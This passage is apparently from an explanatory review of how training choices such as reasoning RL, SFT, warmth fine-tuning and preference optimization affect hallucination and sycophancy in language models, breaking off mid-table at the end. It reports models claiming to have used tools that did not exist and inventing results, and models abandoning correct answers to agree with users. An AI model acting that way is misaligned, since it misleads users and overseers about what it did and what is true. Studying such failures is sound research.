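BrowseComp-Plus does include two measures that come closer to measuring honesty. The first is calibration error, the average distance between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. With the better retriever, GPT-5's error fell from 13.5% to 9.1%, but o3's rose from 12.6% to 16.8% even though it answered more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error with BM25 was 52% at an accuracy of 19%, so its stated confidence was mostly far too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower accuracy with BM25 but an error of only 29%.

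The second measure is the share of a model's citations that point to documents the annotators had marked as evidence. The better retriever raised this share for every model in the table, including Claude Opus 4, which went from 35% to 59%. o3 had a higher share than GPT-5 with both retrievers, although GPT-5 was more accurate with both. The measure doesn't establish that a cited document supports the sentence that cites it, since a document can be relevant to the question without addressing that sentence's claim.

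Few studies hold search fixed and count unsupported claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) appears to come closest. It fixes the documents, the retriever and the model that writes the answer, then checks each claim against its cited source. But its model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Vectara's summarisation test also fixes the documents, but the models don't search for them. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark follows the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source.

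A tester could fill part of this gap in two stages. First, several models would write reports from the same set of saved pages, and the tester would count the unsupported claims in each report. Any difference would come from how the models read and wrote, because none of them had searched. Second, each model would run its own searches over the same document collection. If the difference between two models grew, the increase would come from what they searched for and how they handled the results. The tester could also remove the evidence for some questions and count how often each model reports that it can't find an answer.

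### Models trained with their own search tool

Giving every model the same search engine makes a comparison fairer only if the engine suits the models about equally well, and some developers train a model together with a particular tool. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes how DeepResearcher learned to search through reinforcement learning on the live web, with feedback on the outcome. A model trained this way may learn which kinds of queries its own search engine handles well. Using one engine for all the models removes the difference between engines but adds a difference in how familiar each model is with the engine.

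The invented rates of unsupported claims below show how much this could matter.

| | With A's tool | With B's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 14% |
| Model B | 13% | 7% |

The two models perform almost equally in their own products. B would do 5 points worse than A if both were tested with A's tool, and A would do 7 points worse than B if both were tested with B's. A commentator could then attribute either gap to training that made the weaker model less honest, when the cause was that the model was tested without the tool it was trained to use.

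Evidence on the size of such effects is mixed. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the open research model DR Tulu with different retrievers over a fixed collection of scientific papers. With ten results per search, DR Tulu found the right paper for 81% of short questions using BM25, which matches words, and 49% using ReasonIR, which matches meaning. On BrowseComp-Plus, ReasonIR had beaten BM25 with every model tested. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to DR Tulu's tendency to write queries as strings of keywords, which suit BM25. They didn't test whether training had produced that tendency.

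Other results suggest that models can adapt fairly well. Tongyi-DeepResearch, another open model, was trained both to search and to open full documents. *AgentIR* reports that removing the second tool lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points with any of eight retrievers, and raised it slightly with two. *AgentIR* also trained a new retriever on Tongyi's own searches. Compared with the version before that training, it raised accuracy by 17.6 points for Tongyi, 14.2 for GLM-4.7 and 19.4 for gpt-oss-120b, so the benefit was not particular to Tongyi. All these figures measure accuracy, and a change of tool could affect invented claims differently. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the basic question of how well an agent trained with BM25 performs after a switch to another kind of retriever.

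Outside researchers would learn the most by running each model with its own search tool, its rival's, and one that neither developer used in training. Commercial products rarely allow all three. Rao and colleagues ran into a minor version of this problem when they added their link checker. Google's API didn't let them use its search and a custom tool in the same request, so Gemini had to search first and check its links in a separate turn, while the other two models could do both at once. A developer could run a more direct test by training the same starting checkpoint twice, each time with a different search tool, and then evaluating both resulting models with each tool.

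## What comparisons between released models can show about causes

If a tester compares pinned snapshots of two models using the same prompts, settings and search tools, any remaining honesty gap comes from the weights, and so from some difference in how the models were trained. The more of their training the two models share, the further the tester can narrow down that difference.

### Four contrasts, from weakest to strongest

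A base model is the model that pretraining produces, and post-training is everything a developer does to it afterwards.

| Contrast | What the models share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | The test | Pretraining data, size, architecture and every later stage |
| Successive versions from one developer | Perhaps some data, code and methods | Whatever the developer changed, usually without a full list |
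| A base model and its assistant | Pretraining | All of post-training, including the ability to follow the test's format |
| Siblings trained from one base | Pretraining, and usually the ability to answer in the right format | Two post-training recipes, each with its own data, objective and length |

Some models, like GPT-6 Astra, differ from their predecessors even in pretraining, so successive versions can have less in common than readers might assume from their names. A base model and the assistant trained from it share the same pretraining, but they are hard to test in the same way. The base model continues text and hasn't learned to answer questions in a chat, so testers usually put worked examples in its prompt, and its score depends partly on how well those examples work.

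Siblings, models that share a base, give the cleanest contrast available among released models. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The one post-trained only with reinforcement learning answered 58.5% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, and the one post-trained only with SFT, on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, answered 63.0%. Their pretraining was identical, so it can't explain the 4.5-point gap. But different teams trained the two models on different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of choosing reinforcement learning over SFT.

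### Six pairs in which the reasoning model did worse

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out many steps before answering, are the main test case for such comparisons. OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1, while DeepSeek reported better SimpleQA results for R1. Researchers then compared more pairs of models.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four smaller models distilled from R1 (through SFT on reasoning that R1 had produced) with Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 assistants of the same size. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two answers; and HalluQA, which is in Chinese. They report that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on all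 three.

The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs. The last row shows two OpenAI models that Li and Ng also tested but didn't include among the six pairs.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
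| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng attribute the increase to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. However, four of their six reasoning models learned to reason through SFT on R1's output, without reinforcement learning. The two distilled models in the table declined more than R1 on TruthfulQA and HaluEval. Either distillation passes on and amplifies a fault that reinforcement learning created, or something else in how these models were trained has a large effect.

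Some of the HaluEval scores probably don't measure hallucination. A model that picked between the two answers at random would be right about half the time, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 11.6% of the time. Li and Ng's prompt required the final answer inside special tags, so the model may often have failed to use the tags or to finish its response.

The distilled models also weren't trained from the assistants they were paired with. Yao and colleagues list plain base models as the starting points for the distilled Qwen 14B and Llama 8B, but Li and Ng compared them with the Instruct versions, which the original developers had post-trained. The gap therefore combines the effects of distillation on one model with the effects of instruction training on the other. If instruction training had taught the Llama assistant to avoid common misconceptions, the distilled model could look worse only because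 it never had that training.

OpenAI's pair shows the reverse, as o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Only the HaluEval difference is clearly larger than sampling error, but it is enough to show that the pattern isn't universal.

### Twelve pairs with mixed results

Yao and colleagues grouped twelve pairs by recipe and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. In the table, "SFT then RL" means SFT on long worked reasoning followed by RLVR.

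| Recipe | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT then RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT then RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
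| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
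| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models with the full recipe improved on both tests. The other eight all got worse on the average of the two, although only four of them got worse on each test separately. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either one alone tends to increase it.

Both studies compare DeepSeek's R1 and V3, with opposite results. In one, R1 answered more factual questions correctly than V3, but in the other it gave fewer truthful answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Both findings can be right, since the tests measure different things, but neither supports the general claim that R1 hallucinates more or less than V3. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) present the two studies together and describe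 the effect of the full training recipe as debated.

The evidence for the full recipe is also weaker than it would be with four true before-and-after pairs. Qwen3-32B is a single set of weights tested in two modes, so comparing them shows the effect of a setting, not of training. GLM-4-Z1-9B's starting model was never released, so Yao and colleagues substituted an assistant from the same family. They also compared R1 with the V3 assistant because they couldn't readily run its base model. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base, GLM-4-32B-Base. It gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA, about one standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and 2.7 points on TriviaQA, well beyond one standard error.

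Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a missing answer counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues found that in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong SimpleQA answers, the model repeated the same flawed thought. In their example it never reached an answer, so it was marked wrong even though it hadn't told the user anything false.

### Why the recipe labels don't isolate a cause

Yu and colleagues classify the evidence from the twelve pairs as confounded because data, rewards and optimization change together between recipes. Models trained with the "RL only" recipe also share other features. According to Yao and colleagues, companies generally use the full recipe for flagship reasoning models, while models trained with reinforcement learning alone are usually intermediate models that help produce training data.

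Suppose companies include many general-knowledge questions when post-training flagship models but use only mathematics for intermediate models. The flagship models could then do better on TriviaQA because of those questions, even if the order of SFT and reinforcement learning made no difference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no training themselves and call for studies that control the data, the number of updates and the training settings.

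Their evidence about the models' internal activity doesn't fill the gap. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether a model's answer would be correct, and report that the probe became much less accurate after SFT or reinforcement learning alone. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they print are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores. This looks like a copying error, so the probe results are best set aside.

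### Regression over 92 open models

With many models, a researcher can try to separate the effects of training choices statistically. A regression predicts each model's score from its recorded features and estimates how the prediction changes with one feature while the others stay the same.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, did this for 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded size, architecture, the amount of training text and the shares of it that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic sources. Their regression combines many small decision trees, so it can pick up effects that don't follow a straight line. For TruthfulQA, its average error was 2.75 points with only model size and amount of text, and 2.29 points with the further features. (Predicting the median score for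 every model gives an error of 3.72 points, so there was not much variation to explain.)

The paper's abstract reports a "negative association of web data with truthfulness", but the regression can't establish that training on less web text makes a model more truthful. Such an effect is plausible, since the web repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

The feature linked to lower TruthfulQA scores is the share of a model's unprompted writing that looks like web pages, not the documented share of web text in its training data. Many developers don't publish their data mixture, so Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages with no prompt and used another model to classify them. In a check on models trained on three public datasets, the share of web-like passages correlated closely with the real share of web text (0.92, compared with 0.37 for books). But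 it measures the model's behaviour, so anything else that makes a model write like a web page would also raise it.

Developers also make their choices in combination. Liu and colleagues note that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi series, produce more question words, which suggests practice at answering questions. If such models also write less web-like text, the benefit of that practice may appear in the regression as an effect of using less web data. Another feature selected for TruthfulQA was the type of layer normalization, a technical detail of the network. It might affect truthfulness, or it might only indicate when a model was built.

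Some of the 92 models share training data, so they are not 92 independent pieces of evidence. Seventeen belong to the Pythia family, which EleutherAI trained at different sizes on one corpus, with and without duplicates removed. Another eleven are Salesforce's CodeGen models, which come in three data mixtures. These 28 models therefore provide only five examples of how data affects truthfulness.

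Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as observational. As a check, they also trained small models with different shares of web text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA followed the predicted trend, but their other measure, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers, was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The models had 460 million parameters and were trained for only a tenth of a full run, so both results are weak evidence about large models.

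None of the 92 models had any post-training, so the regression provides no evidence about the effects of user-feedback rewards, RLVR or the other choices that commentators usually blame for differences between commercial assistants.

### Ten models and twenty choices

For closed models the problem is worse, and arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose that ten models differ in twenty training choices, that each choice adds or subtracts a fixed number of points from the hallucination rate, and that the tests contain no noise. Each model then provides one equation:

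rate = starting rate + effect of choice 1 (if made) + … + effect of choice 20 (if made).

Ten models give ten equations, but there are 21 unknowns (the starting rate and the twenty effects). If any set of effects fits the data, infinitely many do. For example, if two models differ in three training choices and their rates differ by 6 points, the effects could be 6, 0 and 0 points, or 0, 0 and 6, or 10, −4 and 0. Each set would produce the same two rates.

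Asking each model more questions makes the ten rates more precise but does not add an equation. Testing more models would help if their developers had varied the training choices independently, but if two choices always occur together, their effects cannot be separated no matter how many models are tested.

This example also assumes that the tester knows which training choices each developer made. For closed models, most of those 200 yes-or-no entries are unknown. If the effect of one choice depends on the others, the tester also has to consider combinations of choices. Twenty choices allow 1,048,576 combinations, and the tester has seen ten.

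Researchers can get a unique answer by assuming, for instance, that only a few training choices matter, but the answer then depends on their assumptions as much as on the models.

### Claims that released models can test

Comparisons between released models are better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them, because a single counterexample can refute a claim that a training choice always has some effect. Yao and colleagues used this approach to test the idea that a model hallucinates more the more its weights change in post-training. On average, GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had moved nearly 300 times as far from its base model's as DeepMath-Zero's had. Yet GLM-4-Z1-32B became more accurate on both tests, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

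However, a comparison can only refute a claim about the things it compares. R1's higher SimpleQA score is a counterexample to the claim that reasoning models always know fewer facts than their ordinary counterparts. But it doesn't refute the claim that reinforcement learning reduced R1's accuracy, because another part of R1's training could have raised accuracy by more than reinforcement learning lowered it.

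Comparisons can also shorten the list of possible causes. If two models share a training choice, that choice can't explain a difference between them on its own, though it may change the effect of a choice they don't share. Dates can also rule out causes. If a snapshot from March already has the higher hallucination rate, a reward the developer introduced in May didn't cause it.

A tester can also bound an effect by making an explicit assumption. R1 was 7.8 points less truthful than V3 on TruthfulQA. If everything apart from the reasoning training moved the rate by at most 5 points in either direction, and the effects add up, then the reasoning training lowered truthfulness by between 2.8 and 12.8 points. If the other differences could have moved the rate by 10 points in either direction, the range runs from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 17.8, and even the direction of the effect is unknown.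 Stating the assumption at least lets a reader who disagrees with it work out a different range.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often face a similar problem when one region adopts a policy and another doesn't. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second region from the change in the first. The example below applies this method to invented sycophancy rates for two AI companies.

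| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, which added a user-feedback reward | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Company B, which did not | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the reward is

(20 − 12) − (13 − 10) = 5 points.

Subtracting each company's old rate removes lasting differences between them, such as a writing style that the judge tends to mark as sycophantic. Subtracting B's change removes anything that affected both companies equally, such as more AI-written text on the web.

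The estimate is correct only if A's rate would also have risen by 3 points without the new reward. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and it usually fails for language models because companies change many things in each release. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, this method would have attributed the effects of everything in the update to the user-feedback reward. Unannounced changes at B can also bias the estimate. If B added training that cut its sycophancy by 3 points, its rate would have risen by 6 without that training, and the true effect of A's reward would be 2 points instead of 5. B might also have introduced a reward similar to A's.

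A tester can check whether the two companies' rates moved in parallel over several earlier versions. This evidence is useful but fairly weak, since there are seldom many comparable versions and a new release can break an old pattern. The result may also depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. If B had gone from 4% to 7%, the estimate would still be 5 points, but B's rate would have grown by 75% and A's by 67%, so the company without the reward would have changed more in relative terms.

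The parallel trends assumption is most believable when both models start from the same checkpoint. Their starting honesty rates are then identical and cancel out, which leaves a simple comparison of their final rates. However, the two post-training recipes may still differ in more than the choice under study.

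## Training experiments that change one thing at a time

Few pairs of released models start from the same checkpoint and differ in only one training choice. Researchers can create such pairs by running ablations on open models. Each differently trained copy of the starting model is called an arm of the experiment.

Besides a common starting checkpoint, the arms need the same data and the same amount of computation, because an arm that trains for longer may change more for that reason alone. Using the same number of training steps may not equalize computation. If one arm writes out long reasoning and the other doesn't, the first has far more text to learn from in the same number of steps.

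Each recipe needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose the hallucination rate varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap between two single runs of different recipes then has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many test questions the researchers ask. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error from run-to-run variation falls to 1.9 points.

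The researchers should also choose the test and the checkpoint before they see any honesty results. A training run produces many checkpoints, and picking the one with the widest gap would exaggerate the effect.

### Reasoning and invented tools

In one experiment in *The Reasoning Trap*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require a model to call software tools. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning before each call. Both used the same data, reward, optimizer and training settings.

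The researchers then gave the models 296 requests that they couldn't fulfil because the necessary tool was missing. In one example, a user asked the original model to look up a restaurant's address with a tool that didn't exist, and the model claimed to have used it and made up an address in "Foodville". In a second test, the models had only one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model judge counted the responses in which a model invented or misused a tool.

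| Training after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Direct tool calls | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before tool calls | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

With no tools available, the hallucination rate was 48.8 percentage points higher in the arm that reasoned than in the arm that didn't. Sampling error can't explain that gap on 296 requests, and variation between runs probably can't either, although the researchers give only one figure per arm. The rise from 34.8% to 41.4% is much less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning may therefore have had little effect on this test.

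The matched arms therefore differ only in whether the model must reason in writing, but that requirement changes several things at once. The reasoning arm learned the task much better, as its higher reward shows, and hallucination may rise as a model gets better at using tools, whether or not it reasons. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training, so one could compare the direct arm with an earlier reasoning checkpoint that had the same reward, 0.28.

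The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of reasoning during the test. Testing each arm with reasoning switched on and off would separate them. When no tools were available, switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode without further training raised its rate only slightly, from 4.1% to 5.4%. This suggests that training accounts for most of the 48.8 points, but Qwen3-8B is a different model with a much lower starting rate.

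The second test is harder to interpret because the prompt for reasoning models told them to think before calling functions, while the prompt for the others left out the instruction to think. Both prompts also told the model that it needed to call functions, which pushed it towards the behaviour that the test counts as an error. The first test gave all models the same short prompt, so its figures are better evidence.

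Scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than 3 points after training with reasoning, so a general loss of that ability is unlikely to explain the rise in invented tool use. Invented tool use also rose in a separate run where the researchers trained the model only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which means practice with tools isn't necessary for the effect. But that run had no matched comparison run without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning was responsible.

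Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so neither arm could earn a reward by saying that a tool was missing. The result might have been different if some tasks had rewarded that answer.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with RLVR on competition mathematics problems, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward.

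Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this loss of abstention the hallucination tax.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for instance with a key number missing. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on these. After this training, the same model declined 85% of the test problems, whereas reinforcement learning on the original problems had lowered its abstention rate from 30% to 8%.

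A short calculation shows why 10% can be enough. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable. Let u be the chance that the problem is unanswerable, and let p be the model's chance of getting it right if it is answerable. Answering scores (1 − u)p on average, and "I don't know" scores u. Abstaining therefore never scores higher when u is 0, but when u is 0.1 it scores higher whenever p is below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A model that learns to spot missing information can do better still.

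The same calculation implies that the model should also give up on hard problems that do have answers. Accuracy on 40 questions from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models, though losses on larger tests were usually smaller.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions after the mixed training, compared with 9% after the standard training. But a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%, and the tests with answerable questions covered only mathematical problems. These tests therefore can't show whether the model had learned which facts it didn't know or had stopped answering factual questions altogether.

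The share of unanswerable training data needed also depended on the model. At 10%, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It began to abstain reliably only at 30%.

### How a correct answer can teach a falsehood

A reward can also reinforce particular false statements, even when it is given only for correct answers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes how this happens in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

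1. The model writes several responses to a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In one response, the reasoning places Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then reaches the right answer.
2. The checker looks only at the final answer and gives the response full reward.
3. GRPO compares this reward with the average for all the responses to that question. A response that beats the average gets a positive "advantage", and the same advantage applies to every token in it.
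4. The update makes all of those tokens more likely, including the ones that place Everest in Arizona.

To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal used another model to find false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options, then tested checkpoints from before and after the update. The memorization score is the average rate at which later checkpoints choose the falsehood, minus the rate just before the update.

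Across six open models and two sets of questions, the average score was 4.83 percentage points. For falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set, it was 0.17 percentage points. The paper's summary incorrectly gives both figures as percentages. Based on the results for each model, the average rate of choosing a reinforced falsehood rose from about 57.0% to 61.8%, a relative increase of 8.5%.

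The difference between percentage points and percent matters more for abstention. When "None of the above" was an option, the share of questions on which models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points, from about 29.5% to 22.3%, which is a relative drop of about a quarter.

Retracting a falsehood gave almost no protection. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by less than 0.1 points on average. Memorization was strongest on the hardest questions, and GRPO's formula offers a possible reason. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a share c of the responses is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of

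√((1 − c)/c).

This value is 0.58 when six of eight responses are correct and 2.65 when only one is, so training reinforces a falsehood in the only correct response more than four times as strongly as a falsehood in one of six.

Falsehoods in responses with wrong final answers had an average memorization score of about −1.1, although they came from the same training. This is the best evidence that the reward matters, because it means that producing a falsehood during training isn't enough to explain the increase. Neither replacing GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, nor a penalty for moving too far from the starting model made much difference to the scores.

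Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that the multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would state these falsehoods unprompted. They found that the probability of generating the falsehoods in response to the original question also rose. But they compared different statements within the same training runs, not models trained with different rewards, so their results don't show how much another reward would have changed a model's overall hallucination rate.

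Li and Ng tried one such reward, using an automated verifier to check each sentence of a model's reasoning against supplied evidence. Training made false sentences in otherwise successful responses less likely instead of more likely. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but their method also added the verifier's scores to the overall reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to a single change.

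### Training for warmth

SFT on a friendlier tone can also make a model less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, while trying to keep their content the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) on the rewritten conversations. The training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025).

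Ibrahim and colleagues chose which checkpoint to test based on warmth, which levelled off after two passes through the data. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'.

When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points are specific to the false belief and could be sycophancy.

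Any fine-tuning might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in these models' errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, which makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on these conversations in itself caused the warm models' additional errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. They could check the effect of length. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their errors still showed an increase of 6.99 points.

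Asking for warmth in the system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) also reports mixed results from such prompts. A prompt asking for warmth throughout lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same kind of prompt raised a Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its accuracy on medical reasoning. The paper presents these results as a challenge to the earlier findings. They do challenge a general claim that warmth always reduces accuracy, but they don't contradict the fine-tuning results, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The paper also suggests that the detailed prompt helped Llama reason, which would be an effect of the prompt's other content rather than of warmth.

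### What fine-tuning a closed model reveals

GPT-4o is a closed model, so Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't train it on their own computers. According to the preprint, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of a model on examples the customer supplies. The customer can test the resulting model but can't see its weights. This lets outsiders run training experiments on a commercial model, with each version starting from the same original snapshot.

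The experiment shows that warmth training can make the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o less accurate. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had already trained that snapshot for warmth, or how many of its existing errors came from such training. Everything OpenAI did beforehand is the same in both arms, so the comparison is fair but can't measure the effects of those earlier choices.

The cold version of GPT-4o performed about as well as the original. This is weak evidence that the original's warmth was not causing many errors, since making the model colder might have removed some of them. It is weak because a small amount of cold fine-tuning could change a model's tone without undoing whatever the original training had done to its accuracy.

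The snapshot is also older than the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. That update used a reward based on user feedback, which is a different training choice from fine-tuning on warm replies, even if both encourage agreement.

### From "can cause" to "did cause"

These experiments support claims that a training choice can change honesty, at least in the models tested. To say that it did so in a particular product, one also has to know that the developer made that choice and that the product would otherwise have been more honest.

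Model size is one reason an effect might not carry over to frontier models. The matched arms in *The Reasoning Trap* used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The same researchers also tested released pairs of models with no tools available. The reasoning version's hallucination rate was 26 points higher for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, but only 2.4 points higher for one with 235 billion. Such pairs can differ in more than reasoning, but these results give no reason to expect a 49-point effect in a frontier model. There is better evidence that the warmth effect carries over, since it appeared in all five models tested, including GPT-4o.

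The effect of a training choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. Shi and colleagues' standard training reduced abstention, but reinforcement learning that includes unanswerable questions could increase it. A developer that trains for warmth could prevent some of the loss of accuracy by adding examples in which the model corrects users kindly.

Later stages of training can weaken an effect that an earlier stage produced. *The Reasoning Trap* applied a further round of DPO to a model trained with reasoning, using pairs in which the preferred response admitted that a tool was missing. The model's hallucination rate with no tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, while its reward on SynTool fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Testing only the final model would have underestimated the harm done by the earlier stage. But the falsehoods that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked generally persisted through a second pass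 of the same reinforcement learning.

If a company releases a model with a warmer tone and a factual error rate 7 points higher than its predecessor's, the similarity to the 7.43-point increase in the warmth experiment is no evidence that warmth was responsible. The experimental figure is an average over five other models and depends on the training data and tests. The company may also have made other changes in the same release.

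Outsiders can still use the experiments to decide what to test. In the warmth experiment, the gap in errors widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and most of the models kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the new product's extra errors were just as common on MMLU and didn't increase when users were sad, warmth training would be a less likely explanation. If the errors did follow the experimental pattern, warmth training would be more plausible, but a reward based on user feedback might produce the same pattern. Only the developer's records could show which method it used.

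## Tracing sycophancy through open training pipelines

Most training experiments add one stage to a finished model, but real models go through several, and sycophancy is usually attributed to one of them. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) and Hugging Face (SmolLM3), publish a checkpoint after every stage and most of the training data, so outsiders can measure when sycophancy appears. All three models go through SFT and then preference optimization, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with RLVR.

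Many researchers blame preference optimization for sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests this by running SycEval, the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT on each published stage of the three models. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The paper concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and SFT.

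*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that preference optimization made one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, much more sycophantic. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer without offering another. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

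### Six measurements of OLMo 3 7B

The first two rows of this table are from Blank and colleagues, and the next three are from *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The last row is from Huang and Cai, who wrote a moral verdict for the model and measured how much more often it abandoned that verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

| What the test measures | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
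|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after a bare challenge | not tested | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user names a wrong one | not tested | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Correct answers abandoned in SycEval | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
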